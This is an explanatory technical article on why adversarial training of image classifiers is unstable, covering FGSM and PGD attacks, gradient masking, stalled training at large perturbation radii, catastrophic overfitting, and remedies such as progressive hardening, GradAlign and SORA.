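# Why adversarial training is unstable, and how progressive hardening and interval bounds help

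## Adversarial training and the ways it can fail

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks robust to deliberately altered inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within a set limit, to raise the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is), and the network learns from the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, and it is still the most popular defence of its kind, but it is harder to run than ordinary training. A run can produce a network that gives the same answer to every input, lose nearly all the network's robustness within a few hundred weight updates, or end with a network that only looks robust. Two remedies are progressive hardening, which starts with easy alterations and makes them harder as training goes on, and interval bound propagation, which trains the network on a guaranteed upper bound on the loss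 that any allowed alteration could cause.

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a strong image classifier of the day gave it a different label. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the same method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

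An input usually counts as "close" to the original if each coordinate, which for an image means each pixel value, differs by at most ε, the perturbation radius. These inputs form a box around the original, called an ℓ∞ ball. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is usually written as a fraction over 255. The standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, sets ε to 8/255. MNIST images are nearly pure black and white and tolerate larger changes, so the usual figure there is 0.3.

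### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is a search, with the weights fixed, for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer.

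In practice, training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. The training program draws a batch of examples, attacks each one using the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked inputs, and updates the weights. It then discards the attacked inputs because they were tailored to the old weights. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum. Neither assumption holds for common networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs.

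Finding the exact inner maximum during training is infeasible because the problem is NP-complete for networks built from piecewise-linear units. Training methods therefore approximate it, and two approximations matter most.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by the full ε in that direction:

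x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the box around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step α, smaller than ε, along the sign of that gradient.
4. Pull any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

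For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack with a step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so each training update takes eight pairs of passes. Ordinary training takes one pair, and single-step training with FGSM is attractive because it takes only two.

To check whether PGD gets near the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many local maxima that were far apart, but the loss values there were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is fairly good evidence that PGD gets near the true maximum for the networks they tried, but they granted that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist.

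### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. Its weights are w = (2, −1). At x = (0.5, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the answer is A, which we assume is correct.

A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 2δ₁ − δ₂. To push the score down as far as the box allows, lower the first input by ε and raise the second by ε. The score then drops by 2ε + ε = 3ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the numbers are:

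| ε | Worst input | Score | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.6 | A | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.3 | A | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.65) | −0.15 | B | 0.77 |

The answer flips once ε passes 0.2. Here FGSM finds the exact worst input, because the loss rises as the score falls and the loss gradient therefore has signs (−1, +1) everywhere in the box. PGD would reach the same corner in more steps.

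The outer minimisation would now adjust the weights. Changing w to (2, 0), for instance, gives a clean score of 1.0 and a worst-case score of 0.5 at ε = 0.25, so the model still answers A and the worst-case loss drops from 0.77 to 0.47. Real training is much harder because it has to find weights that do this for all the training examples at once.

With two inputs, the damage is modest. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

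They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly, but this explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works against ordinary networks, but it takes one long step based only on the slope at the starting point. If the loss rises and then falls along the way, FGSM overshoots the peak.

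### Why measured robustness depends on the attack

Any perturbation inside the box produces a loss no higher than the maximum. An attack therefore yields a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a weak attack yields a low one. As De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, set out, a verifier (a procedure that reasons about the whole box at once) supplies the opposite bound:

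loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss bound from a verifier

A successful attack proves that the network fails on that input. An unsuccessful one proves very little, because a better attack might have succeeded.

This gives three measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure is incomplete unless the attack is named. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the answer correct under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy against the true worst case, which is what people care about, lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy under the best available attack.

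A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. They also cited an earlier paper that had tested its defence with FGSM alone and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. This cannot be real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

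*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make results comparable. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls. One maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that depends only on the relative gaps between the network's outputs. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

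Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell by only three percentage points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack, so a robust accuracy measured with it can still be too high. Occasionally, a proof limits how large this error can be. One MNIST model in their collection scored 93.96% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3 and had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. On popular image benchmarks, however, the best robust accuracy is often much higher than the best certified accuracy.

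Many of the large drops came from gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that still exist. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 1,000 can cause this. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class gets so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found nearly this situation in a published CIFAR-10 model, and dividing its outputs by a constant made PGD effective again. Another model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of their PGD but 0% under the full AutoAttack.

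The problem was already familiar. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They also listed symptoms that anyone can check:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
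- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them.
- Random sampling inside the box finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate, or an unlimited ε leaves some inputs unbroken.

The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues showed none of these symptoms, which is a large part of why researchers trust it. Even so, researchers have been slow to learn to check for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a much more recent defence whose gradients were masked, and two existing tests would have given strong evidence of this beforehand.

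### What "unstable" means

From here on, "unstable" describes a training run whose course or outcome changes abruptly, or whose outcome depends heavily on the random seed or on settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs (full passes over the training data). Small differences between runs are normal and don't count as instability. For example, when Goodfellow and colleagues repeated one adversarial training run with five seeds, four networks had a clean test error of 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%.

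*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 13, its accuracy against PGD suddenly dropped while its accuracy against FGSM jumped. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that whether such a drop happens can depend on the attack's starting point and step size, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) found that the result of multi-step training also depended strongly on the learning rate when ε was large.

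"Stable" also has two other meanings in machine learning. In learning theory, an algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the model it produces. Theorists use this property to bound the gap between training and test error, but it doesn't describe sudden drops during training, such as those at epoch 13. People also call a trained network stable, or robust, when small changes to its input don't change its output. A network can be perfectly stable in this sense even though its training failed, for example if it gives the same answer to every input.

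Four failures recur in the literature:

- In a collapse to a constant classifier, the network ends up giving the same output for every input, as Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained small networks against PGD.
- In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to multi-step attacks falls to near zero, often within a single epoch according to Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, while the network still resists the single-step attack it trains on.
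- In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test data gradually falls while robust accuracy on training data keeps rising, which widens a gap that Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, describe as typically larger than in ordinary training.
- In an explosion of interval bounds, the lower and upper limits that interval bound propagation computes for the network's units grow so far apart that the resulting bound on the loss is useless.

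Robust overfitting is the weakest fit for the definition because it develops gradually. It is included because the finished network's robustness depends on the epoch at which training stops. Gradient masking is not on the list because it is a fault in the measurement, though it can hide a training failure from anyone monitoring the run. For example, someone who monitored the 2021 run with FGSM alone would have seen robust accuracy rise at epoch 13.

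## Why training stalls when perturbations are large

A run that collapses to a constant classifier often never leaves the region where it started. Its weights start at small random values and its loss starts near the level of random guessing, where it stays if ε is large. Liu and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the worst-case loss. Its gradient can change abruptly between almost identical settings of the weights, and near the usual starting point its gradient weakens as ε grows.

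### How the gradient can jump

Let g(x, θ) be the ordinary loss on one example and G(θ) the highest loss anywhere in the box around x. Assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, meaning that two constants limit how fast its gradient with respect to the weights, ∇g, can change. M limits the change per unit of movement in the weights. L, which is a number here and not the loss function, limits the change per unit of movement in the input:

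‖∇g(x₁, θ) − ∇g(x₂, θ)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ for all inputs x₁, x₂ and all weights θ

Now take two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be their worst-case inputs. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of G at θ₁ is the ordinary gradient at x₁, and likewise for θ₂. Therefore:

‖∇G(θ₁) − ∇G(θ₂)‖ = ‖∇g(x₁, θ₁) − ∇g(x₂, θ₂)‖

≤ ‖∇g(x₁, θ₁) − ∇g(x₁, θ₂)‖ + ‖∇g(x₁, θ₂) − ∇g(x₂, θ₂)‖

≤ M ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ≤ M ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL

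The second line splits the change into a part due to the weights and a part due to the input. The third line applies the two constants, and the final step holds because two points in the same box are at most 2ε apart.

As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the first term shrinks to zero but 2εL does not. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the gradient changes smoothly. In adversarial training, a tiny weight update can move the worst-case input from one side of the box to the other, and the gradient can then jump by up to 2εL. The loss stays continuous but has a kink, like the bottom of a V.

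This is only an upper bound, so it allows jumps but doesn't prove that any occur. If the worst-case input moves smoothly, there are none. The bound is also loose for most networks, because L has to cover the steepest case over all inputs and weights. Liu and colleagues call it tight in the sense that the worst case can reach it, which requires two worst-case inputs exactly 2ε apart. The smoothness assumption also fails for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have kinks of their own. For those networks, Liu and colleagues add constants to the bound, and the 2εL term remains.

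The derivation uses exact worst-case inputs, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that PGD only approximates them, with no guarantee of coming close. The 2εL limit still holds because the last step needs only two inputs from the same box. With PGD, however, the limit applies to the jump in the update that training computes, and part of that jump may come from the attack ending at a different local maximum.

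### A weak signal at the start

A one-weight version of the earlier two-input classifier shows both effects. Its score is wx, and a positive score again means "A". The training data are x = 0.5, labelled A, and x = −0.5, labelled B, so both inputs have a margin of m = 0.5, their distance from the point where the answer should change. With the logistic loss, the worst-case loss is the same for both:

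G(w) = log(1 + exp(−mw + ε|w|))

Any positive w classifies both inputs correctly, and does so robustly as long as ε is below 0.5. The slope of G is close to −(m − ε)/2 for small positive w and −(m + ε)/2 for small negative w.

| ε | Slope just below w = 0 | Slope just above w = 0 | Lowest worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | approaches 0 as w grows |
| 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | approaches 0 as w grows |
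| 0.45 | −0.475 | −0.025 | approaches 0 as w grows |
| 0.6 | −0.55 | +0.05 | 0.693, at w = 0 |

The slope jumps by exactly ε at w = 0, where the worst-case input switches from one end of the interval to the other. The ordinary gradient there changes by 0.5 per unit of input, so the bound 2εL is exact with the local value L = 0.5. With the global L of about 1.1, the bound is more than twice the true jump, even in this tiny model.

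The third column gives the slope that moves the weight towards a good classifier. Its size falls eightfold, from 0.2 at ε = 0.1 to 0.025 at ε = 0.45. The weight also has to grow eight times as large to reach the same worst-case loss, so gradient descent with a small learning rate needs about 64 times as many steps. Training still reaches that loss eventually, because the slope always moves the weight in the right direction.

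Once ε exceeds m, the slope of the loss becomes positive for w > 0, so training moves the weight back toward zero. The minimum is then at w = 0, where the model gives every input the same score. This is the true optimum, because the attacker can move both inputs to x = 0, where no classifier can tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with any number of classes. It holds because the attacker can set the whole input to zero if ε is at least as large as every coordinate. A linear model without constant terms then gives all K classes the same score, so its worst-case loss is at least log K whatever its weights are. Setting all the weights to zero gives exactly log K, which is therefore the lowest worst-case loss the model can reach.

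With ten classes, log K is about 2.303. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but their loss starts close to the same value. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.303 for random weights at ε = 0 and 2.307 at ε = 8/255. A training loss that stays around 2.3 is therefore a sign that the network has learned nothing yet.

### What the gradients of real networks do

Liu and colleagues tracked a ResNet18, a common mid-sized image network, through its first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10. With a larger ε, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the robust training error fell more slowly. Small convolutional networks on MNIST behaved the same way. This matches the one-weight model, although small gradients alone can't explain every stalled run. Adam, the optimiser in the MNIST experiments, rescales its steps, so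 uniformly small gradients should not slow it much. Small gradients probably do more harm when the random variation between batches is large by comparison.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which perturbs the weights instead of the inputs during training, reports that large perturbations quickly drive training into flat regions with small gradients, where it makes little progress beyond its initial state. Because the setting is different, this result supports the explanation for input perturbations only by analogy.

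ReLU networks can also get stuck permanently. A unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every training input. Dead units make a network less sensitive to perturbations, so adversarial training tends to produce more of them. If all the units in one layer die, the layers after it receive the same input every time and give a constant output, while the layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning. Liu and colleagues say this usually happens in narrow networks at large ε.

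To test whether worst-case inputs move abruptly, they shifted the weights of trained networks a short distance in two opposite directions, attacked the network at both points and compared the perturbations. Along a random direction, the two perturbations were nearly the same. Along the direction in which the loss curves most, the perturbations were much less alike, and the robust error rose sharply. This is good evidence that a small change in the weights can move the worst-case input a long way. It does not prove a true discontinuity, because the shifts were finite and PGD only approximates the worst-case input.

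*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found, in both theory and experiments, that the loss surface is even more jagged when the attacker can change only a few pixels, but by a lot, than under the usual limits on perturbations. That fits the derivation, since the worst set of pixels can switch suddenly. The jaggedness was also correlated with catastrophic overfitting, though this does not show that one caused the other.

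Liu and colleagues found that gradients fell almost to zero by the end of ordinary training. In adversarial training they stayed larger, and more so at larger ε, so the weights kept fluctuating. The adversarially trained networks also ended in sharper minima, meaning that the loss curved more steeply around the final weights.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, complicate that last finding. They tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in four kinds of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness usually climbs to about 2/η and stays near that value. In adversarial training, it climbed at first, then oscillated and gradually fell well below 2/η. Random perturbations did not have this effect, so changing the inputs at every step is not enough to cause it.

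The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues compared finished networks trained at different radii on random batches, while Feng and Paudice compared adversarial with ordinary training, used the whole dataset for every update and replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. Still, we can no longer safely say that adversarial training makes the loss ever sharper. Feng and Paudice also note that sharpness studies, including their own and that of Liu and colleagues, hold the adversarial examples fixed while computing the curvature. These measurements therefore leave out the movement of the worst-case input, which produces the 2εL term.

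### Stuck, or nothing to learn?

A high training loss at large ε can mean that the optimiser has missed a robust classifier in the model class, or that the class doesn't contain one. In the one-weight model, the first happens at ε = 0.45 if training stops too early, and the second happens at ε = 0.6. The loss curve alone doesn't distinguish them, because both runs stay near the loss of a constant classifier.

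The strongest evidence that a run was stuck is a robust classifier with the same architecture at the same ε, found another way. One such classifier is enough, provided that its robustness survives a strong attack or comes with a proof. In MNIST experiments by Liu and colleagues at ε = 0.4, the narrowest networks failed to train at a constant ε but reached competitive results when ε rose gradually from zero. Without the second set of runs, a reader might naturally have concluded that these networks were too small.

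Failed training runs, however many, are usually not enough to show that there is nothing to learn. Overlapping boxes are enough, because if the boxes around two inputs with different labels overlap, no classifier can be robust on both. For images, all boxes overlap once ε reaches 0.5, which is why the uniform-grey attack works. In general, only with a linear model and logistic loss can a failed run show that there is nothing better to learn. The worst-case loss is then convex, so there are no bad local minima, and a run that has converged has found the best that the model class offers.

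Even then, the weights that minimise the loss may not maximise accuracy. Suppose that three quarters of the inputs in the one-weight model have a margin of 0.5, the rest have a margin of 0.2, and ε is 0.45. Any positive w is robust on 75% of the data. But the average margin is only 0.425, which is less than ε, so the slope of the training loss just above w = 0 is +0.0125. The loss is therefore lowest at w = 0, and minimising it successfully produces a constant classifier.

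Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent can also make very slow progress when a robust classifier exists. For a training run of T steps, they construct a single example with one large coordinate and very many tiny ones. A linear classifier that uses only the large coordinate is robust. Each tiny coordinate is smaller than ε, so its best weight is zero, and the slope changes sign there just as it does at ε = 0.6 in the table above. Gradient descent keeps overshooting zero in all the tiny coordinates at once, and the loss this adds outweighs the progress on the large one. After T steps, the worst-case loss is still above a fixed level that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If the run continues forever, the loss goes up infinitely often.

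In this example the kinks slow training, which the 2εL bound alone could not show. The example is very artificial, though, because it needs 1.6 billion coordinates for 100 steps at ε = 1. It also doesn't show that a run can never recover, since Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent eventually drives the loss to zero on any fixed dataset that a linear model can separate robustly. The loss falls at a rate of roughly 1/t after t steps.

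### Starting from a network trained at a smaller radius

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) used PGD to adversarially train a small convolutional network on MNIST for 30 epochs and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150. When training started from random weights, the adversarial loss failed to fall properly once ε was above about 0.35 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

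Researchers tried to fix stalled training at ε = 0.4 on MNIST by changing the random initialisation, optimiser, learning rate, PGD settings and architecture, and by using batch sizes from 16 to 10,000. None of these changes worked. Training with FGSM did reduce the loss, but the resulting network had masked gradients.

Training succeeded at a larger radius when it started from a network already trained adversarially at a smaller one. Starting from the weights for ε = 0.3, five more epochs at 0.4 reduced the loss. The loss also fell when moving from 0.35 to 0.45, and on CIFAR-10 when moving from 8/255 to either 16/255 or 32/255. Weights from ordinary training did not help, so the benefit comes from the starting network's robustness and not just from pretraining.

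Shaeiri and colleagues tested the networks with 200 steps of PGD. The MNIST results, as percentages, were:

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 only | 98 | 91 | 15 |
| ε = 0.3, then 0.4 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| ε raised gradually from 0 to 0.4 | 98 | 95 | 91 |

At ε = 0.4 the random start had failed, so these runs were stuck. Theory also suggests that a robust classifier exists at this radius. Shaeiri and colleagues analysed idealised images in which each pixel is either 0 or 1. If ε is below 0.5, rounding every pixel recovers the original image, which defeats the attack. MNIST digits are close to this ideal. However, they also proved that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even with full knowledge of the data distribution. Unless P = NP, no efficient general method can therefore check how much robustness is possible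 at a given ε.

A low training loss needs checking with stronger attacks, because a network can learn to defeat only the coarse attack used in training. This happened when Shaeiri and colleagues, starting from ε = 0.3, trained a network at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. The network scored 80% against the PGD attack used in training. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps cut this to 30%, and an attack that used the actual gradient instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%. The same stronger attacks made no significant difference to the network trained at ε = 0.4, which also withstood 100 million random perturbations per image. Shaeiri and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results or certified accuracy, so the 90% could still be somewhat too high, but it is very unlikely that this network also learned to defeat only a coarse attack.

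To see why the better start helps, they also computed the adversarial loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final weights. From random weights, the curve was convex at small ε but not at large ε, so gradient descent following the line would have had to get past a region where the loss rises. From the weights trained at 0.3, the curve was close to convex. This fits the idea that a robust classifier exists but is hard to reach from a random start. A single line through a high-dimensional space is weak evidence, however, because training doesn't follow that line and could go around an obstacle on it.

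The results on CIFAR-10 are much less convincing:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Extending the training to 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that radius from 18% to 32% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The 18% baseline is a network trained at 8/255, though, not one trained at 16/255 from random weights. At 32/255 the final network reached 16%, compared with 10% for always giving the same answer. The training loss did fall, so training from random weights had missed something that could be learned, but there may be little for this architecture to learn at such a large radius.

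Gradually raising ε within a single run gave equally mixed results. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues raised it by 0.01 per epoch and matched the two-stage method. On CIFAR-10, they tried several linear and exponential schedules, but every network either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Other schedules have since worked better on that dataset.

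## Sudden loss of robustness in single-step training

Unlike a stalled run, which never becomes robust, a run with catastrophic overfitting trains well at first and then suddenly loses its robustness to PGD but not to FGSM. The training loss still looks normal, and the network can even classify FGSM-altered images more accurately than the originals.

Wong, Rice and Kolter identified this failure in *Fast is better than free* while looking for a faster substitute for PGD training. "Free" adversarial training already existed. It trains several times in a row on each batch and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, but it still needed more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, whereas ordinary training takes minutes. Free training also carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, so its attacks rarely start from the clean image.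 According to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because of this starting point. They gave FGSM a random start inside the box, and the networks were about as robust as PGD-trained ones if training did not collapse.

Some networks are less prone to collapse than others. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. It scored 25.4% against both FGSM and ten-step PGD (PGD-10), so it had not collapsed. The same architecture collapsed on PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue, where it scored 82% against FGSM and 8% against PGD-10.

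### How FGSM can miss the worst case

Suppose that, for some image, the loss along the direction FGSM chooses is 4(δ/ε)(1 − δ/ε), where δ is the distance moved.

| Distance δ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4/ε |
| ε/4 | 0.75 | 2/ε |
| ε/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3ε/4 | 0.75 | −2/ε |
| ε | 0 | −4/ε |

The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = ε. The loss there is 0, the same as at the clean image, though it would be 4 if it had kept rising at its initial rate. PGD with steps of ε/4, the ratio that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, reaches ε/2 after two steps, where the loss is 1.

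FGSM training computes the loss only at δ = ε. That loss is already zero, so the weight updates do nothing to lower the peak at ε/2. The perturbation also depends on the weights, so an update can reduce the training loss either by making the network more robust or by changing the shape of the loss so that FGSM produces a harmless perturbation. Interval bound propagation computes a bound over the whole box, so its bound would have to include the peak.

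Real networks show much the same pattern after a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM at other radii. Its accuracy was 38% at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, so a larger perturbation could do less damage than a smaller one. PGD at 3/255 cut accuracy to 0.2%. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of particular sizes but not others in the box. Training at a larger radius moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to larger perturbations.

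The example shows how FGSM training can fail, but not why a robust network suddenly develops such a bump. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation has led to a different remedy.

### Random starts and extra noise

With a random start, FGSM adds uniform noise to the image, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes its step and clips the result back into the box. If the step is ε, the clipping shortens the attack. A pixel whose noise points in the attack direction ends at the edge of the box, ε from its original value, while a pixel whose noise points the other way ends ε/2 from its original value on average. Averaged over thousands of pixels, the image therefore moves about 0.75ε in the attack direction. In the example above, the loss at that distance is 0.75 instead of 0.

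According to Teymourian and colleagues, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) explains the success of random starts by their smaller effective perturbation. A smaller perturbation makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the loss could bend at 0.75ε just as it could at ε.

Random starts can fail. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three runs at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 collapsed to 0% against PGD-10. Random starts can also fail at a small radius. Teymourian and colleagues used them to train a ResNet-18 at only 3/255 on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, and it scored 0.06% under AutoAttack.

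N-FGSM, the method de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues proposed in *Make Some Noise* (2022), can draw the noise from a wider range than the box and doesn't clip the result back. The noise acts as data augmentation, so the network in effect trains on FGSM attacks against noisy images. Without clipping, a step of ε again moves the image by ε on average in the attack direction. N-FGSM still resists collapse better than a random start does, so a shorter attack can't fully explain the resistance. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the variety of the perturbations matters more, because a network can't become robust at only a few fixed points if the perturbations keep changing.

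In their experiments, N-FGSM still worked at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with 61% clean accuracy and 29% against PGD-10. On TissueMNIST it scored 48.4% under AutoAttack, close to PGD training's 48.7%. But on PathMNIST at 8/255 it scored only 1.9%. Other combinations of noise and step size did somewhat better there, but scores on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply.

### Loss of local linearity

A loss is locally linear around an input if its gradient with respect to the input is nearly the same throughout the box. When this holds, FGSM finds the worst case in the box, as it did for the two-input classifier in the first section. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that FGSM training depends on local linearity and collapses when the network loses it. They measure local linearity by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box.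 A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

They then added a penalty for poor alignment, called GradAlign, to the training loss:

training loss + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

η is uniform noise from the box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, making them smaller does not reduce it. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, avoided collapse at larger radii than before, and its results came closer to those of PGD training. The results were averaged over five seeds without early stopping, so they did not depend on saving the network before it failed.

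This is fairly strong evidence, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the collapse went away. The timing also fits. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked batch by batch, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy against FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy against PGD only around batch 3,825.

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign step by step and found that they could remove the alignment penalty if they kept the noise and added it to the images. Explicit alignment is therefore not necessary, but this doesn't refute the explanation, since training on noisy images may itself keep the loss closer to linear.

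GradAlign also fails in some settings. Zhao and colleagues saw it collapse in all three runs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, which conflicts with the original results at large radii. Differences in learning rate, training length or penalty strength could explain the conflict. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ on PathMNIST, and none gave more than 8.7% accuracy against PGD-10. These failures are stronger evidence against the remedy than against the explanation behind it, because a penalty can be too weak to keep the loss linear.

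FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, so it fails when that approximation does. A deeper problem is that this doesn't explain why the loss becomes nonlinear so suddenly after many epochs of staying nearly linear.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, lets the loss bend and adjusts the attack to it. If the loss along the attack direction is a quadratic curve, two slopes are enough to locate its peak. Let g be the gradient where the attack starts, p the signs of its coordinates, and g′ the gradient after a step of size a. The ratio

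r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

is the share of the original slope that remains after the step, and the peak lies at a distance of a / (1 − r). In the example, a full step of ε changes the slope from 4/ε to −4/ε. That gives r = −1 and a peak at ε/2, which is exactly right. If r is 1 or more, the loss isn't flattening out and the method takes the largest step it allows.

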